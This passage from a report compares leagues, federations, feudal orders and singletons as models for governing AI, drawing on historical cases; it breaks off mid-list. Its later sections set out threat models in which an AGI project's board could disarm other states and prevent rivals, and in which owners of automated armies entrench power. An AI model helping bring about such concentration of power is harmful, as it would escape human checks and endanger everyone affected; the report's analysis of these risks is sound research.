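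Voluntary contributions would probably fail selectively, as they did in America. Members might pay for tests of their own models but neglect the search for hidden data centres abroad. Better inspection wouldn't solve this, because Congress knew exactly what each state owed and still couldn't make it pay.

A levy on advanced chips would resemble the import duty that Congress wanted, because a union could collect it at a few factories, much as officials could have collected the duty at a few ports. But the countries with those factories might object, as New York did, to giving up income they could collect themselves. Members would be wise to agree on the levy at the founding, when those countries can still ask for something in return.

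Single-member vetoes would also cause more trouble, because the union would often have to revise its limit on training. The Americans and the Swiss escaped their vetoes by breaking the rules, and both were lucky that it turned out well. In an AI union, the member most able to break the rules would be the one the others most need to restrain.

Holland is the most encouraging precedent for a union in which one member pays and leads, because it shows that such a member can accept an equal vote for a long time if it needs the others. Stone and his co-authors modelled cooperation between states and found that a large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute a lot, and builds institutions for it, while a smaller leader forms a broader coalition whose members commit to less. By that logic, an American-led AI union might work best with a few close allies. A union of the United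 States and China would be closer to the case that Madison and Hamilton thought hopeless, in which neither member could force the other to pay. And if the leader's AI eventually let it do without its partners' chips, soldiers or markets, it would no longer need them, as Holland needed the other members, and would have less reason to stay.

The Dutch and Swiss also had enemies outside their unions. A union of all the major AI powers would have no such enemy, unless its members feared AI itself about as much as the Dutch feared Spain. So far, governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

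The slow pace of change in these leagues is the hardest condition to reproduce in a union of AI developers. Holland's share of the budget hardly changed between the early seventeenth century and the 1790s, so the provinces could keep using an old agreement. The Swiss took 33 years to replace their treaty with a constitution, and the Americans took six to get from the first request for an import duty to the convention of 1787. These leagues lost money and sometimes lives through delay, but the delay didn't upset the balance of strength between members, which it could do among AI developers.

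## Why did some federations last and others fail?

The federations that replaced the American and Swiss leagues still exist, but a stronger centre doesn't guarantee survival. Adeney (2017), in *Does ethnofederalism explain the success of Indian federalism?*, counts 27 federations in 2016 and lists 25 occasions since 1950 when a federation broke up or became a unitary state. A few countries, such as Pakistan and Nigeria, appear on the list more than once.

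### Threats, parties and capable members

The best-known theory comes from William Riker, who also supplied the usual definition of a federation. *Origin, Operation, and Significance* (Volden, 2004) summarises his view that federations begin as a bargain among political leaders with expansionist and military aims. Some want more territory but would rather not take it by conquest. The others give up part of their independence because they fear an enemy or hope to share the gains of a stronger state.

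That explains why a federation forms, but not why it lasts once the enemy is gone. Riker thought its survival depended on the party system. If one disciplined party governs both the centre and the members, its leaders can give orders to governors regardless of what the constitution allows. If politicians at the centre depend on local party organisations they don't control, they have a reason to leave the members' powers alone. Riker thought the United States had been centralised from its founding, so he gave its loosely organised parties much of the credit for preserving the states.

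Threats explain little about why states federate, though, because nearly every new state has had enemies, including those that became unitary. Riker's survey covered only federations, so it couldn't compare the two. Some federations also formed without a bargain between independent states. India, Belgium and Spain already had central governments, which gave powers to regions largely to contain conflicts at home. The political scientist Alfred Stepan calls these "holding together" federations, as opposed to the "coming together" kind Riker had in mind.

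Daniel Ziblatt raises a different objection in *Structuring the State*, his 2006 book on the unification of Italy and Germany. One strong kingdom led each unification, Piedmont in Italy and Prussia in Germany, and leaders in both countries considered a federation. Italy became a unitary state in 1861 and Germany a federation in 1871. If federations form because the strongest party can't conquer the rest, Italy should have been the more likely federation, since Piedmont was less dominant than Prussia. Ziblatt argues that most German states had working parliaments and administrations that could tax, conscript and keep order, so Prussia could leave those tasks to them. The southern Italian kingdom collapsed in 1860, and Piedmont found nobody there who could carry out a federal bargain.

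Ziblatt has only two main cases, and his theory explains how federations are founded better than how they survive. But he shows that members must be able to do the work the constitution reserves for them, which neither threats nor voting rules can ensure. A country in an AI union might have the legal power to inspect data centres, but without engineers who can do it, the country would soon ask the union's central authority to inspect them on its behalf.

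### Armed states in the early American union

In the early United States, the states protected themselves partly by keeping their own armed forces. Congress could call out the state militias, but the states appointed the officers. In 1860 the regular federal army had only about 16,000 men in a country of 31 million people.

In *The Philadelphian system* (2009), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people don't have to choose between anarchy, in which states may attack one another, and hierarchy, in which a ruler may oppress everybody. The American union from 1787 to 1861 was something in between, which he calls "negarchy". The union had no monopoly of legitimate violence, so it was not a full state, but its members had too little autonomy to count as independent countries.

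Mutual restraint worked when the parties could compromise. In 1832 South Carolina declared two federal tariffs void and began to raise troops. At President Andrew Jackson's request, Congress authorized the use of force, but it also lowered the tariff, and the state withdrew its declaration.

Slavery was much harder to compromise on. For decades Congress kept the numbers of free and slave states roughly equal, for example by admitting Missouri alongside Maine. Weingast argues that this balance reassured slaveholders because it gave the South a veto in the Senate. But the free states were growing faster, and after California joined them in 1850 the South never regained equality. By 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states. The Whigs and Democrats had connected the two regions, but the Whigs collapsed in the 1850s and the Democrats split in 1860. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency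 that year without any electoral votes from slave states.

Eleven states then tried to leave. Their militias, which were supposed to guard against despotism, gave them the beginnings of an army, and the war killed more than 600,000 people. Deudney's system had lasted about seventy years and protected slavery throughout. It depended on a balance between two groups of members, and unequal growth destroyed that balance.

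### When one member outweighs the rest

Prussia had about 60 per cent of the population of the German Empire of 1871 but only 17 of the 58 votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber where the state governments sat. Fourteen votes could block a constitutional amendment, so Prussia could block one alone, and Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg could block one together. Bavaria also kept its own railways and postal service, and its own army in peacetime, and nobody could remove these rights without its consent.

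Prussia could accept such a modest share of the votes because it had other means of control. Its king was the emperor, its prime minister was nearly always the imperial chancellor as well, and its votes alone could stop changes to the laws on the army. The arrangement survived until Germany's defeat in 1918. Prussia's dominance was harder to accommodate in the republic that followed, because different parties often governed Prussia and the centre. In 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree to depose the Prussian government, and two years later the Nazis abolished what was left of the states' independence.

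Jamaica had less reason to want control of a central government. In 1958 Britain united ten of its Caribbean territories in the West Indies Federation. Jamaica had about half of the population but only 17 of the 45 seats in the lower house. The federal government couldn't levy an income tax for its first five years, and its prime minister alarmed Jamaican politicians by suggesting that a later tax might be retroactive. No outside enemy made the islands stay together, and Jamaica could expect independence from Britain on its own. In a 1961 referendum, 54 per cent of Jamaican voters chose to leave.

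The other nine members could have continued, but Trinidad would have had to pay most of the cost. Its premier, Eric Williams, said that "one from ten leaves nought", and the federation ended in May 1962.

Hughes (2017) notes that scholars have mostly debated why the communist federations collapsed, although they were stable for decades. Communist parties designed the federal institutions of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, and party discipline tied the republics to the centre. The Soviet Union was therefore centralised in practice, despite its federal constitution. The Russian Republic had more than half of the Soviet population and could have become a rival to the centre much earlier than it did, but the Communist Party prevented this. For most of the Soviet period, Russia was the only republic without a Communist Party of its own.

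That changed in 1990, when the party gave up its monopoly and the republics held competitive elections. Boris Yeltsin, the new leader of the Russian Republic, complained that Russia was selling oil and gas to the other republics far below world prices. In June the Russian parliament declared that Russian law took precedence over Soviet law. The republic then effectively dismantled the Soviet state banking system. Hale's *Divided We Stand* describes how Russia told local branch managers that it would recognise them as owners if they registered with a new Russian central bank.

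Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, and Yeltsin defeated it. But as Russia began to take over Soviet institutions, Ukraine's leader doubted that those institutions could defend the other republics' interests. Ukrainians voted for independence in December, and Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed a treaty dissolving the Soviet Union.

Yugoslavia's ruling party split along the lines of the republics in January 1990. Serbian leaders later refused to let Croatia's representative take his turn as chair of the collective presidency, which helped set off a series of secessions. Serbia then led an attempt to restore the union by force, which became a civil war and failed.

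### What the comparative figures show

In 2004 Hale tested whether large member regions generally endanger federations by comparing ethnofederal states since the Second World War. A federation is ethnofederal if it deliberately associates at least one region with an ethnic group. Hale classed an ethnic region as a "core" if it had a majority of the country's population, or if its share was at least 20 percentage points larger than the next-largest region's. On his definition, a state collapsed if it lost control of more than half of its minority regions for a year, or if a civil war suspended regular government for a year.

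Seven of the 14 states with a core region collapsed, while none of the 13 without one did. If seven collapses fell at random among 27 states, the probability that all of them would be in the first group is

C(14,7)/C(27,7) = 3,432/888,030, or about 0.004.

This calculation treats the cases as independent, but the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia all broke up during the same upheaval. Without them, the figures are 4 of 11 and none of 13, and the probability rises to about 0.03, so luck is still an unlikely explanation.

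Hale argues that a core region can challenge the centre because its government can claim to speak for much of the country. Minority regions also distrust the centre's promises, since the core may be able to force the centre to break them. And people in the core can easily imagine it as a separate country, because it already has borders and a government.

Nigeria tried both arrangements. In its First Republic, the Northern Region had about 55 per cent of the population. Igbo leaders in the east feared its dominance, attempted a coup and then seceded, which led to the Biafran war of 1967 to 1970. The military government divided the Northern Region into six states. Nigeria has had coups and local violence since then, but not another war on that scale.

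Hale (2005) makes a similar comparison between the Soviet Union, which had a single Russian Republic, and the Russian Federation, which has 57 provinces instead. In the 1990s many provincial leaders complained about Moscow much as Yeltsin had complained about the Soviet government. But they had no common institution to rally around, so Moscow could buy off some and punish others. That helped keep Russia together, but it probably also made it easier for Moscow to turn the governors into its agents later. Dividing the largest member can therefore protect a union against break-up while removing an obstacle to encroachment by the centre.

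Hale's categories affect his results. He counts the Soviet Union as ethnofederal only from 1990, because it held no meaningful regional elections before then. This fits his definition but leaves out almost seventy years in which a union with a core region held together under party rule. Yugoslavia is a borderline case. Hale gives Serbia 42 per cent of its population and Croatia 20, a gap just over his threshold for a core region. The gap is that large only if Serbia includes Kosovo and Vojvodina, two provinces that had largely governed themselves until shortly before the break-up.

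He also counts a state as surviving if it abolished its federal institutions without a civil war. If stability means that the division of authority survives, those cases are failures. Adding them gives 10 failures among the 14 states with a core region and 2 among the 13 without, so the contrast remains but is no longer absolute.

Later events give the theory mixed support. Serbia and Montenegro, which had a core region, separated in 2006. But Belgium, Bosnia and Tanzania, which Hale considered too new to have been properly tested, also have core regions and have lasted about three decades or more. Hale suggests that elaborate power-sharing between ethnic groups may help explain why Belgium and Tanzania lasted. Ethiopia has no core region, but its war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022 killed hundreds of thousands of people by some estimates. The war probably wouldn't count as a collapse under Hale's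 definition, because the national government continued to function elsewhere.

A broader study, Anderson's *Ethnofederalism* (2014), is more favourable to ethnic federalism, finding that such systems have succeeded more often than not since 1945. It includes unitary states that give autonomy to one region. Anderson summarises the results in *For Ukraine and Iraq, the Case for Ethnofederalism* (The Global Observatory, 2014).

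| Type of system | Number | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every major ethnic group has a homeland | 12 | 8 |
| Minorities have homelands, but several regions divide the largest group | 8 | 0 |
| Unitary state with an autonomous ethnic region | 21 | 2 |
| All | 41 | 10 |

These figures support Hale's argument for dividing the largest group, although the two studies share many cases, so they aren't independent tests. Anderson also finds that failed systems had just over five regions on average, while successful ones had about 22. Hale agrees that more regions probably help but thinks a core region matters more. He argues that because fewer than a third of the ethnofederations had more than fifteen regions, the number of regions alone can't explain why so many of the rest survived.

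Anderson is less convincing when he says that none of the failed systems was democratic when it failed, with the partial exception of Serbia and Montenegro. This is hard to reconcile with Czechoslovakia, which held free elections in 1990 and again in 1992, a few months before it split.

### Why raw failure rates mislead

Ethnic federations made up 17 of the 25 failures on Adeney's list, but only 14 of the 27 federations that existed in 2016. This makes them look more fragile, but countries often adopt ethnic federalism because they are already in danger of breaking up. Anderson finds that 31 of the 41 systems he studied followed the failure of centralised institutions, in most cases after ethnic conflict.

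Federations can break up more often than unitary states even if federalism reduces the risk in every country that adopts it. Suppose deeply divided countries have a 40 per cent chance of breaking up under unitary rule and a 25 per cent chance as federations, while other countries have a 2 per cent chance either way. If all the divided countries become federations and all the others stay unitary, federations will break up more than twelve times as often.

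One way to deal with this is to compare each country with itself under different institutions. Anderson (2016) makes this comparison in *Ethnofederalism and the Management of Ethnic Conflict* and concludes that ethnic federalism mostly succeeded where other arrangements had failed, and that where it failed, no alternative could plausibly have worked. The second conclusion is much harder to establish, because nobody tried the alternatives in the same circumstances. The comparison can also overstate federalism's effect, because a country may adopt it when its people are exhausted by war and would have fought less under any constitution.

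Adeney reports critics' reply that federal institutions can create the danger of secession, because a regional government gives separatists money, a democratic mandate and schools in which to teach their version of history. She answers with the example of Tamil Nadu in southern India. After it became a state for Tamil speakers, the party that had opposed northern domination split into several parties, which competed for control of the state government instead of campaigning to leave India. But India also used extreme force to keep Punjab, Kashmir and parts of the north-east. India is one success in a count of countries, even though its federal arrangements worked well for some groups and badly for others.

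These studies compare federations with one another or with earlier and later arrangements in the same countries. They don't compare federations with unitary states that faced similar risks and follow both over time, so they can't show which kind lasts longer on average.

### Slow centralisation in the survivors

Federations that survive don't necessarily keep their original balance of power. Paolo Dardanelli and colleagues compared Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States from their foundings to 2010, and found that power had mostly moved towards the centre. Canada was the exception. Its 1867 constitution let the national government annul provincial laws, but the government last used that power in 1943. In the other countries, the shift was clearer in law-making than in taxation, so anyone looking only at revenue figures can miss much of it.

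War often speeds up this process. Australia's national government took over income tax in 1942 to pay for the Second World War, and the states never got it back. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would let authority over AI move to the centre in an emergency and return afterwards, but the Australian case suggests that members should set the return date in advance.

Economic policy has also mattered. The Centre on Constitutional Change's *Federalism and Regime Change* associates government intervention in the economy with centralisation under both democracies and dictatorships, especially in Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria. Changes between democracy and dictatorship had much less effect on the members' control over policy.

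Gradual centralisation may have helped some federations survive by letting them deal with new problems without replacing the constitution. It may also be slow encroachment on members' powers, which they tolerate because each step is too small to fight over. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

| Feature of lasting federations | Main evidence | Main reason for doubt | Strength |
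|---|---|---|---|
| No single dominant member | Hale's and Anderson's counts; Nigeria before and after the North's division | The German Empire lasted 47 years with one, and Belgium still has one | Moderate, and the best of the six |
| Parties that need support in many regions | American parties before 1860 | Parties may split because the country already has | Moderate |
| Many members | Averages of about 5 in failures and 22 in successes | The United States had 33 states when secession began | Weak to moderate |
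| Democracy | Few failures among democracies | Czechoslovakia; democracy often breaks down in the same crisis | Weak to moderate |
| Members able to govern | Ziblatt's comparison of Germany and Italy | It concerns founding more than survival | Weak |
| A common outside enemy | Riker's survey of foundings | Many federations have outlived the original threat | Weak |

Most plans for an AI union start badly on the best-supported of these features. In Forethought's nine-country project, the United States would hold a majority of the voting shares, so it would meet Hale's definition of a core region if voting shares stood in for population. A government can apply Nigeria's remedy to companies by splitting a dominant developer into firms with separate owners, but no member of an AI union could split up the United States or China.

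## Is a feudal order less stable than a federal one?

A dominant member endangers a federation even though common rules bind that member. A feudal order ought to be less stable still, because no such rules bind its strongest lords. The medieval evidence supports this for peace between lords. It is less clear for the survival of the order, because some feudal kings reigned securely and the Holy Roman Empire lasted for centuries.

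### What historians meant by feudalism

In the mid-twentieth century, historians such as F. L. Ganshof and Marc Bloch focused on a legal bargain in which a lord granted land, called a fief, to a follower, called a vassal, in return for military service. Marxists used the word "feudalism" for a whole stage of economic history.

In a 1974 article, Elizabeth Brown objected that the word "feudalism" had too many definitions to be useful. Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a contested concept* explains that scholars couldn't agree whether England was feudal before the Norman conquest of 1066, because the answer depended on their definition. They had also applied the word to twelfth-century Germany, eighteenth-century France, tsarist Russia and Japan before 1868, which had almost nothing in common. Susan Reynolds went further in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994), arguing that the law of fiefs was largely the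 work of later academic lawyers and had little to do with what medieval courts did. Many medievalists now avoid the word, but Broadstreet defends using it for the system of government in Europe between about 1000 and 1300.

It is hard to say how long "feudalism" lasted because, as Brown and Reynolds argue, there may never have been a single feudal system. But we can still ask what tends to happen in an order where lords hold courts and raise troops as a private right, loyalty is personal, one person can owe duties to several superiors, and no common court can bind the strongest.

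### Private war, divided loyalty and succession

John of Toul, a thirteenth-century French knight, had several lords and wrote down how he would serve both sides if two of them, the count of Grandpré and the countess of Champagne, went to war with each other. If the count was fighting over a quarrel of his own, John would fight for him in person and send the countess the knights he owed for the land she had granted him. If the count was only helping his friends, John would fight for the countess and send the count one knight.

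A powerful defendant could ignore a feudal court. King John of England held Normandy and other lands from the French crown. In 1202 the French king's court summoned him to answer a complaint from his own vassals, and declared the lands forfeit when he didn't come. The French king then needed two years of war to take Normandy. The English barons had the same problem with John at home. Magna Carta, the charter they made him accept in 1215, let a committee of 25 barons seize his castles if he broke its terms. John repudiated it within months, and a civil war followed. Alexander Hamilton saw the same difficulty in leagues, where only an army can penalise a government, but feudal lords didn't even have an agreed list of common powers.

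Personal loyalty also ends when a person dies. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) reports that the deaths of European monarchs between 1000 and 1800 often brought civil or international war, and that rivals sometimes deposed a king in anticipation of his death. A study of 28 states over 800 years, which Opalo quotes in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, finds that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war. It looks at natural deaths because war can also cause a king's violent death.

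The risk was lower under primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, argue that a king needs an heir to keep his supporters loyal, because they want someone who can reward them after his death. An heir may be tempted to seize the throne early, but a young eldest son has time to wait. According to Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, in a sample of 27 monarchies, those with this rule had fewer depositions and longer reigns. A federation has less need of such a rule because its members owe their duties to an office, whoever holds it. A pact between the founders of two AI companies would be closer to the medieval case if it depended on their trust in each other.

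### Did feudal limits make kings safer?

Blaydes and Chaney (2013) argue in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* that feudal institutions made monarchy more stable. They compare how long rulers lasted in Western Europe and the Islamic world. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but European ones later became longer.

*Online Appendix for "The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise"* compares how often rulers lost power by conquest or overthrow, using 1,574 observations. In the eighth century, the chance of a ruler losing power this way was 14 percentage points higher in Western Europe. It was 14 points lower there in the eleventh century and 35 points lower in the fifteenth. Differences in the size of states don't seem to explain Western Europe's longer reigns.

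Blaydes and Chaney attribute the divergence to how rulers raised armies. European kings relied on landholders, who could bargain with them. Many sultans used mamluks, soldiers imported as slaves, so they had less need to bargain with local notables.

A small model in the appendix shows why soldiers who hold land might be less likely to revolt. Suppose N soldiers together hold a share γ of the land, the ruler holds the rest, and a revolt succeeds with probability π. If it succeeds, the soldiers divide all the land equally, and if it fails, they lose their share. Each soldier can expect π/N of the land from revolting and γ/N from staying loyal, so they revolt only if π is greater than γ. Soldiers with 10 per cent of the land would take a 30 per cent chance of getting all of it, but soldiers with 40 per cent would not.

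The model's weakest assumption is that π is fixed. Land also gives soldiers castles, tenants and income to fight with. If holding 40 per cent of the land raises their chance of success to 50 per cent, revolt becomes worthwhile again. The model also treats the soldiers as a single group, so it leaves out wars between lords.

Civil wars are the main reason not to treat long reigns as evidence of a stable order. King Stephen of England reigned for nearly 19 years, most of them during a civil war. Henry III reigned for 56 years and fought his barons both early and late in his reign. The appendix finds that reigns in Japan changed around 1142, about when feudal institutions emerged there, and suggests that feudalism lengthened them. But Japan also had long civil wars in the following centuries.

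Other scholars doubt that feudal limits explain why rulers were secure. Wang (2018), in *Sons and Lovers*, compares more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe between 1000 and 1800, and disputes the view that European rulers were exceptionally secure. China was a centralised empire, so if its emperors were comparably safe, feudal limits can't have been necessary. Wang points to customs of marriage and inheritance instead. Kokkonen and Sundell present primogeniture as a complement to the feudal explanation, but the effects of primogeniture and feudal limits are hard to separate if both spread through the same kingdoms in the same centuries.

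Historians have mostly ignored the argument. Broadstreet reports 319 citations of it, nearly all by other social scientists, and notes two errors in its history. Blaydes and Chaney give Charlemagne much of the credit for levies of troops, but rulers relied on them long before him. Mounted shock combat, the expensive style of fighting that supposedly made kings depend on rich landholders, dates from the late eleventh or early twelfth century, which is a problem for the argument because reigns had already begun to diverge in the tenth.

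The evidence therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that a ruler who has to bargain with armed landholders may be less likely to be deposed than one who depends on soldiers with nothing to lose, even if the landholders keep fighting each other.

### The Holy Roman Empire after 1495

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of German-speaking Europe, tried to stop such fighting without abolishing the lords. In 1495 its assembly banned feuds permanently and set up a court to hear disputes between rulers. The emperor soon had a second court under his own control. By 1512 the empire also had ten regional groups of territories, called circles, which helped enforce judgments and raise troops.

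The ban on private feuds took decades to work. In 1522 the knight Franz von Sickingen attacked the archbishop of Trier, and neighbouring princes defeated him the next year. But feuds gradually died out, and the courts could sometimes discipline a prince. When Duke Karl Leopold of Mecklenburg violated the rights of his nobles, troops from Hanover and Brunswick occupied his duchy in 1719 to enforce a judgment against him. The emperor suspended him in 1728.

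The courts couldn't do the same to the strongest members. When Frederick II of Prussia invaded Saxony in 1756, the empire raised an army against him, but he routed it and its French allies at Rossbach in 1757. The courts also couldn't settle the religious and constitutional conflicts behind the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which killed perhaps a fifth or more of the empire's people.

The empire nevertheless lasted 311 years after the reforms of 1495, longer than the American federation has existed. Hundreds of small territories and cities survived beside far stronger neighbours. Most of them disappeared only after 1803, when Napoleon's victories let the larger princes absorb them, and the last emperor abdicated in 1806.

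It is debatable whether this counts in favour of a feudal order, because the empire was a hybrid. It kept its unequal lords and personal ties, but it also had a public ban on feuds and courts for all its members, which a purely feudal order lacks. Its history suggests that common courts can protect weak members for a long time even if they can't control the strongest one.

### Why sovereign states replaced their rivals

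The political scientist John Ruggie considered the shift from overlapping feudal authority to territorial states the most important change in the context of international politics in a thousand years (quoted in Blaydes and Paik, *The Impact of Holy Land Crusades on State Formation*, 2015). Hendrik Spruyt's *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) examines why territorial states prevailed. Growing trade had weakened the feudal order, and three alternatives emerged: sovereign states such as France, leagues of trading towns such as the Hanse in northern Germany, and city-states such as Venice.

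Spruyt thinks the outcome depended on more than war. A king with final authority over a territory could gradually standardise its coins, measures and laws, which helped merchants. He could also make his subjects keep a treaty. The Hanse found both difficult because its towns could ignore common decisions. In 1468 the English seized Hanseatic merchants' goods in retaliation for an attack on English ships. The Hanse replied that it was not a corporation, so its towns weren't liable for one another. This defence was convenient, but it gave foreign rulers a reason to prefer dealing with a king. Rulers increasingly recognised others who could make the same kind of commitment, and people in weaker units copied the successful form or moved towards it.

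This counts against a feudal order for AI, since an alliance of companies with overlapping private deals would have trouble making a promise that bound all of them. It doesn't show that a federation would do better, because most of Spruyt's winners had one sovereign authority and no entrenched members. City-states and leagues also lasted for centuries before they lost, which would be long enough for most purposes.

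### Private government by AI companies

In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond imagines how AI might bring back private jurisdiction. His scenario assumes that American government changes little while AI improves rapidly. By the early 2030s, AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and more disputes move to private arbitrators with AI judges. Tax revenue falls, inspectors can't keep up, and consumers rely on private companies to certify food and workplaces. Later, neighbourhoods buy drones and share facial-recognition data to keep burglars out. After 2040, cities reincorporate as company towns with checkpoints, and the companies that own the infrastructure decide who may run a new AI system.

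Hammond sees benefits in this. Private providers compete, contracts constrain them, and customers who dislike the rules can leave. But he calls the resulting situation unstable. Militias threaten people outside the secure zones, the army concentrates on internal threats, and national politics becomes a contest between utopian movements. At the end of the scenario, a private city of engineers switches on a superintelligence, and nobody can stop them. The scenario optimistically assumes that the largest models are easy to control, so the danger comes from the breakdown of public authority.

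One of Hammond's examples suggests the opposite. Ride-hailing apps reduced taxis' share of trips in New York from about 90 per cent to 10 per cent in five years, and he treats this as a small change of regime from a public commission to private platforms. But in 2018 the city capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set minimum pay for drivers. The companies had taken over much of the daily management, but the city still had authority over them.

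The same distinction matters for "technofeudalism", the thesis that large technology companies have replaced capitalism with something closer to lordship. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that platforms such as Amazon are no longer really markets, because their owners control which buyers and sellers meet and charge sellers a rent for access, while users produce data without pay. Evgeny Morozov had criticised earlier versions of the idea in *New Left Review* in 2022, arguing that capitalists have always used political power and dispossession as well as markets, so these practices don't show that capitalism has ended. Technology companies also invest heavily and compete with one another, which would be unusual for landlords living on rent.

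Morozov and Varoufakis mainly disagree about how the companies make money, but who can overrule the companies matters more for stability. A platform can expel a seller and hear the appeal itself, which is a kind of private jurisdiction. But courts and regulators in the United States and Europe have forced Apple to change its app store terms, so public authority still binds one of the strongest companies. The comparison with lordship would fit much better if it no longer did.

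In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Nathan Schneider uses "implicit feudalism" to describe how online communities, from large platforms to group chats, tolerate centralised control with little accountability. Running a server takes expertise, so the people who have it, or who employ those who do, gain power over everyone else. By this report's definitions, most of these communities are centralised rather than feudal, because an administrator can revoke anything a member has.

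Schneider used to think the remedy was software with fixed rules. A community could install a referendum module, for example, and connect it to the administrator's powers, so that a vote would automatically remove him. But Schneider found such systems hard to build, and people learned to exploit their rules. He now suggests, reluctantly, that an AI agent could hold the administrator's powers and follow a constitution that members write in ordinary language. Members might keep a right to override the agent by a large majority.

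That would free a community from its technicians, but could make it dependent on the company that supplies the model. Schneider worries about bias from training and hopes that a well-written constitution could compensate for it. But a constitution can't stop the supplier from changing or withdrawing the model. A community that could run its own copy, or switch quickly to another supplier, would be safer.

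### Could automation make lordship permanent?

*The Great Compression* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that a neo-feudal order could be unusually stable. It divides a future society into about 1 per cent who own the computers, energy and models, 5 per cent who do skilled work for them, and 94 per cent whose work nobody needs. It argues that elites have historically shared wealth because they needed workers, needed customers, feared revolution, and felt moral pressure. AI could remove the first three reasons. Machines would do the work, rich people could buy enough to keep the economy going, and automated weapons would not refuse to fire on a crowd. The preprint predicts that any basic income would be just large enough to keep people quiet.

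The model of landholding soldiers helps show how this would work. Suppose dependants receive a share of output and lose it if a revolt fails. If a revolt has a 5 per cent chance of winning everything, owners can keep the peace by giving them slightly more than 5 per cent of output. If automated policing cuts that chance to 0.1 per cent, owners need to give only slightly more than 0.1 per cent. In a much richer economy that might still buy a comfortable life, which is why *The Great Compression* warns more of political irrelevance than of starvation. But the dependants could not stop the owners from reducing the payment later.

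The need for labour gave medieval dependants less leverage than this argument suggests. The Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population and made workers scarce everywhere. In England, wages rose and serfdom faded, but in much of eastern Europe lords eventually imposed harsher serfdom to stop peasants leaving. A lord who needs workers can pay them more or hold them by force, and his choice depends on whether they can organise, flee or find another protector. Automation would remove a reason to coerce people as well as a reason to reward them.

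Force is the more important part of the argument. Lords needed knights, and knights could change sides. An owner with an automated army would not need knights, although he would still need people to build, repair and update the army until machines could do that too. Whoever supplied the updates might be able to disable the army or turn it against him. Developers can also train AI systems to refuse some orders. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, its Claude models should not help anyone seize power illegitimately. Such training is a safeguard only while owners can't train or buy a system without it.

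Revolts also succeed with help from a rival power, which the preprint leaves out. It includes the American Revolution among the revolts that depended on enforcers siding with the people, but the British army fought the colonists for eight years, and the colonists won with help from France, Britain's rival. If several owners share power in the future, one of them might similarly arm a rival's dependants. To prevent this, the owners would have to agree not to do it, and nothing in a feudal order makes them keep such an agreement.

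*The Great Compression* includes this rivalry in one of its three models of future government, where owners replace the state and bargain among themselves like medieval lords, sometimes going to war. Automated armies might protect the owners from their dependants, but not from each other. Medieval lords seldom destroyed all their rivals, partly because their vassals had limited duties and other loyalties. An owner whose army had no such limits or competing loyalties could press a war much further. If he defeated all his rivals, his rule might last, but the order would no longer be feudal.

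## Would a single centre of control be more stable?

Some people argue that a single centre would be desirable as well as durable, because separate powers can't reliably stop one another from building dangerous technology.

### The case for a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It need not be a tyranny. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone.

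Suppose two states would each prefer that neither built a certain weapon, but both build it because each expects the other to cheat on a treaty. A singleton could ban the weapon for everyone. It would still have to find hidden laboratories or data centres, but it could punish whoever ran them, including those too strong for a union of equals to discipline. Bostrom expects the same benefit in other contests, such as a race to settle space that uses up the resources at stake, or competition that slowly changes human life in ways nobody wants.

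He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies. The trend is less steady than this suggests, since the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires broke up. His stronger reason is that a party with a decisive lead in a technology such as AI could stop everyone else from catching up.

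### How an AGI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers that possibility. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide which rules and goals to train into it, and the obvious choice is to make the project's governing board its final authority. If the AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems that might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival. Nobody could then force the board to give power back, though it could choose to.

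For one project to gain control, AI progress would have to be fast, long-lasting and concentrated in that project. A company is less likely to manage this than a government or a coalition, because its government can watch it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a government's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment, but they would find it harder to restrain a coalition that included the chip suppliers.

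Forethought tentatively concludes that this scenario strengthens the case for a project led by several democratic governments under a temporary agreement. Company boards have no experience of governing political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore them. If several governments shared control and one turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. But outsiders are least able to stop the kind of coalition that is safest for its own members.

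The case for admitting only democracies is weaker. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while extending representation to all eight billion adds only about one or two more. The second step looks small only because the measure is logarithmic; it would bring in most of humanity. A survey of 24 countries offers better support. Overall, 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with only 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project.

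Countries outside the project would need a share of the benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought doesn't explain what would make the promises credible once the project could disarm those countries.

### Would secure power improve a ruler?

The AI safety researcher Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that a person with truly secure power would probably become a better person over time. Herd doesn't consider concentrating power this way safe. He would rather people built no artificial superintelligence (ASI) until they had better plans, or built one that acted on good values of its own. But he expects the first very powerful systems to obey instructions, and he thinks spreading them widely would be even more dangerous.

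His argument has five premises:

- Most people wish others more good than harm.
- Past rulers did harm mainly because they feared losing power, wanted resources or believed false reports.
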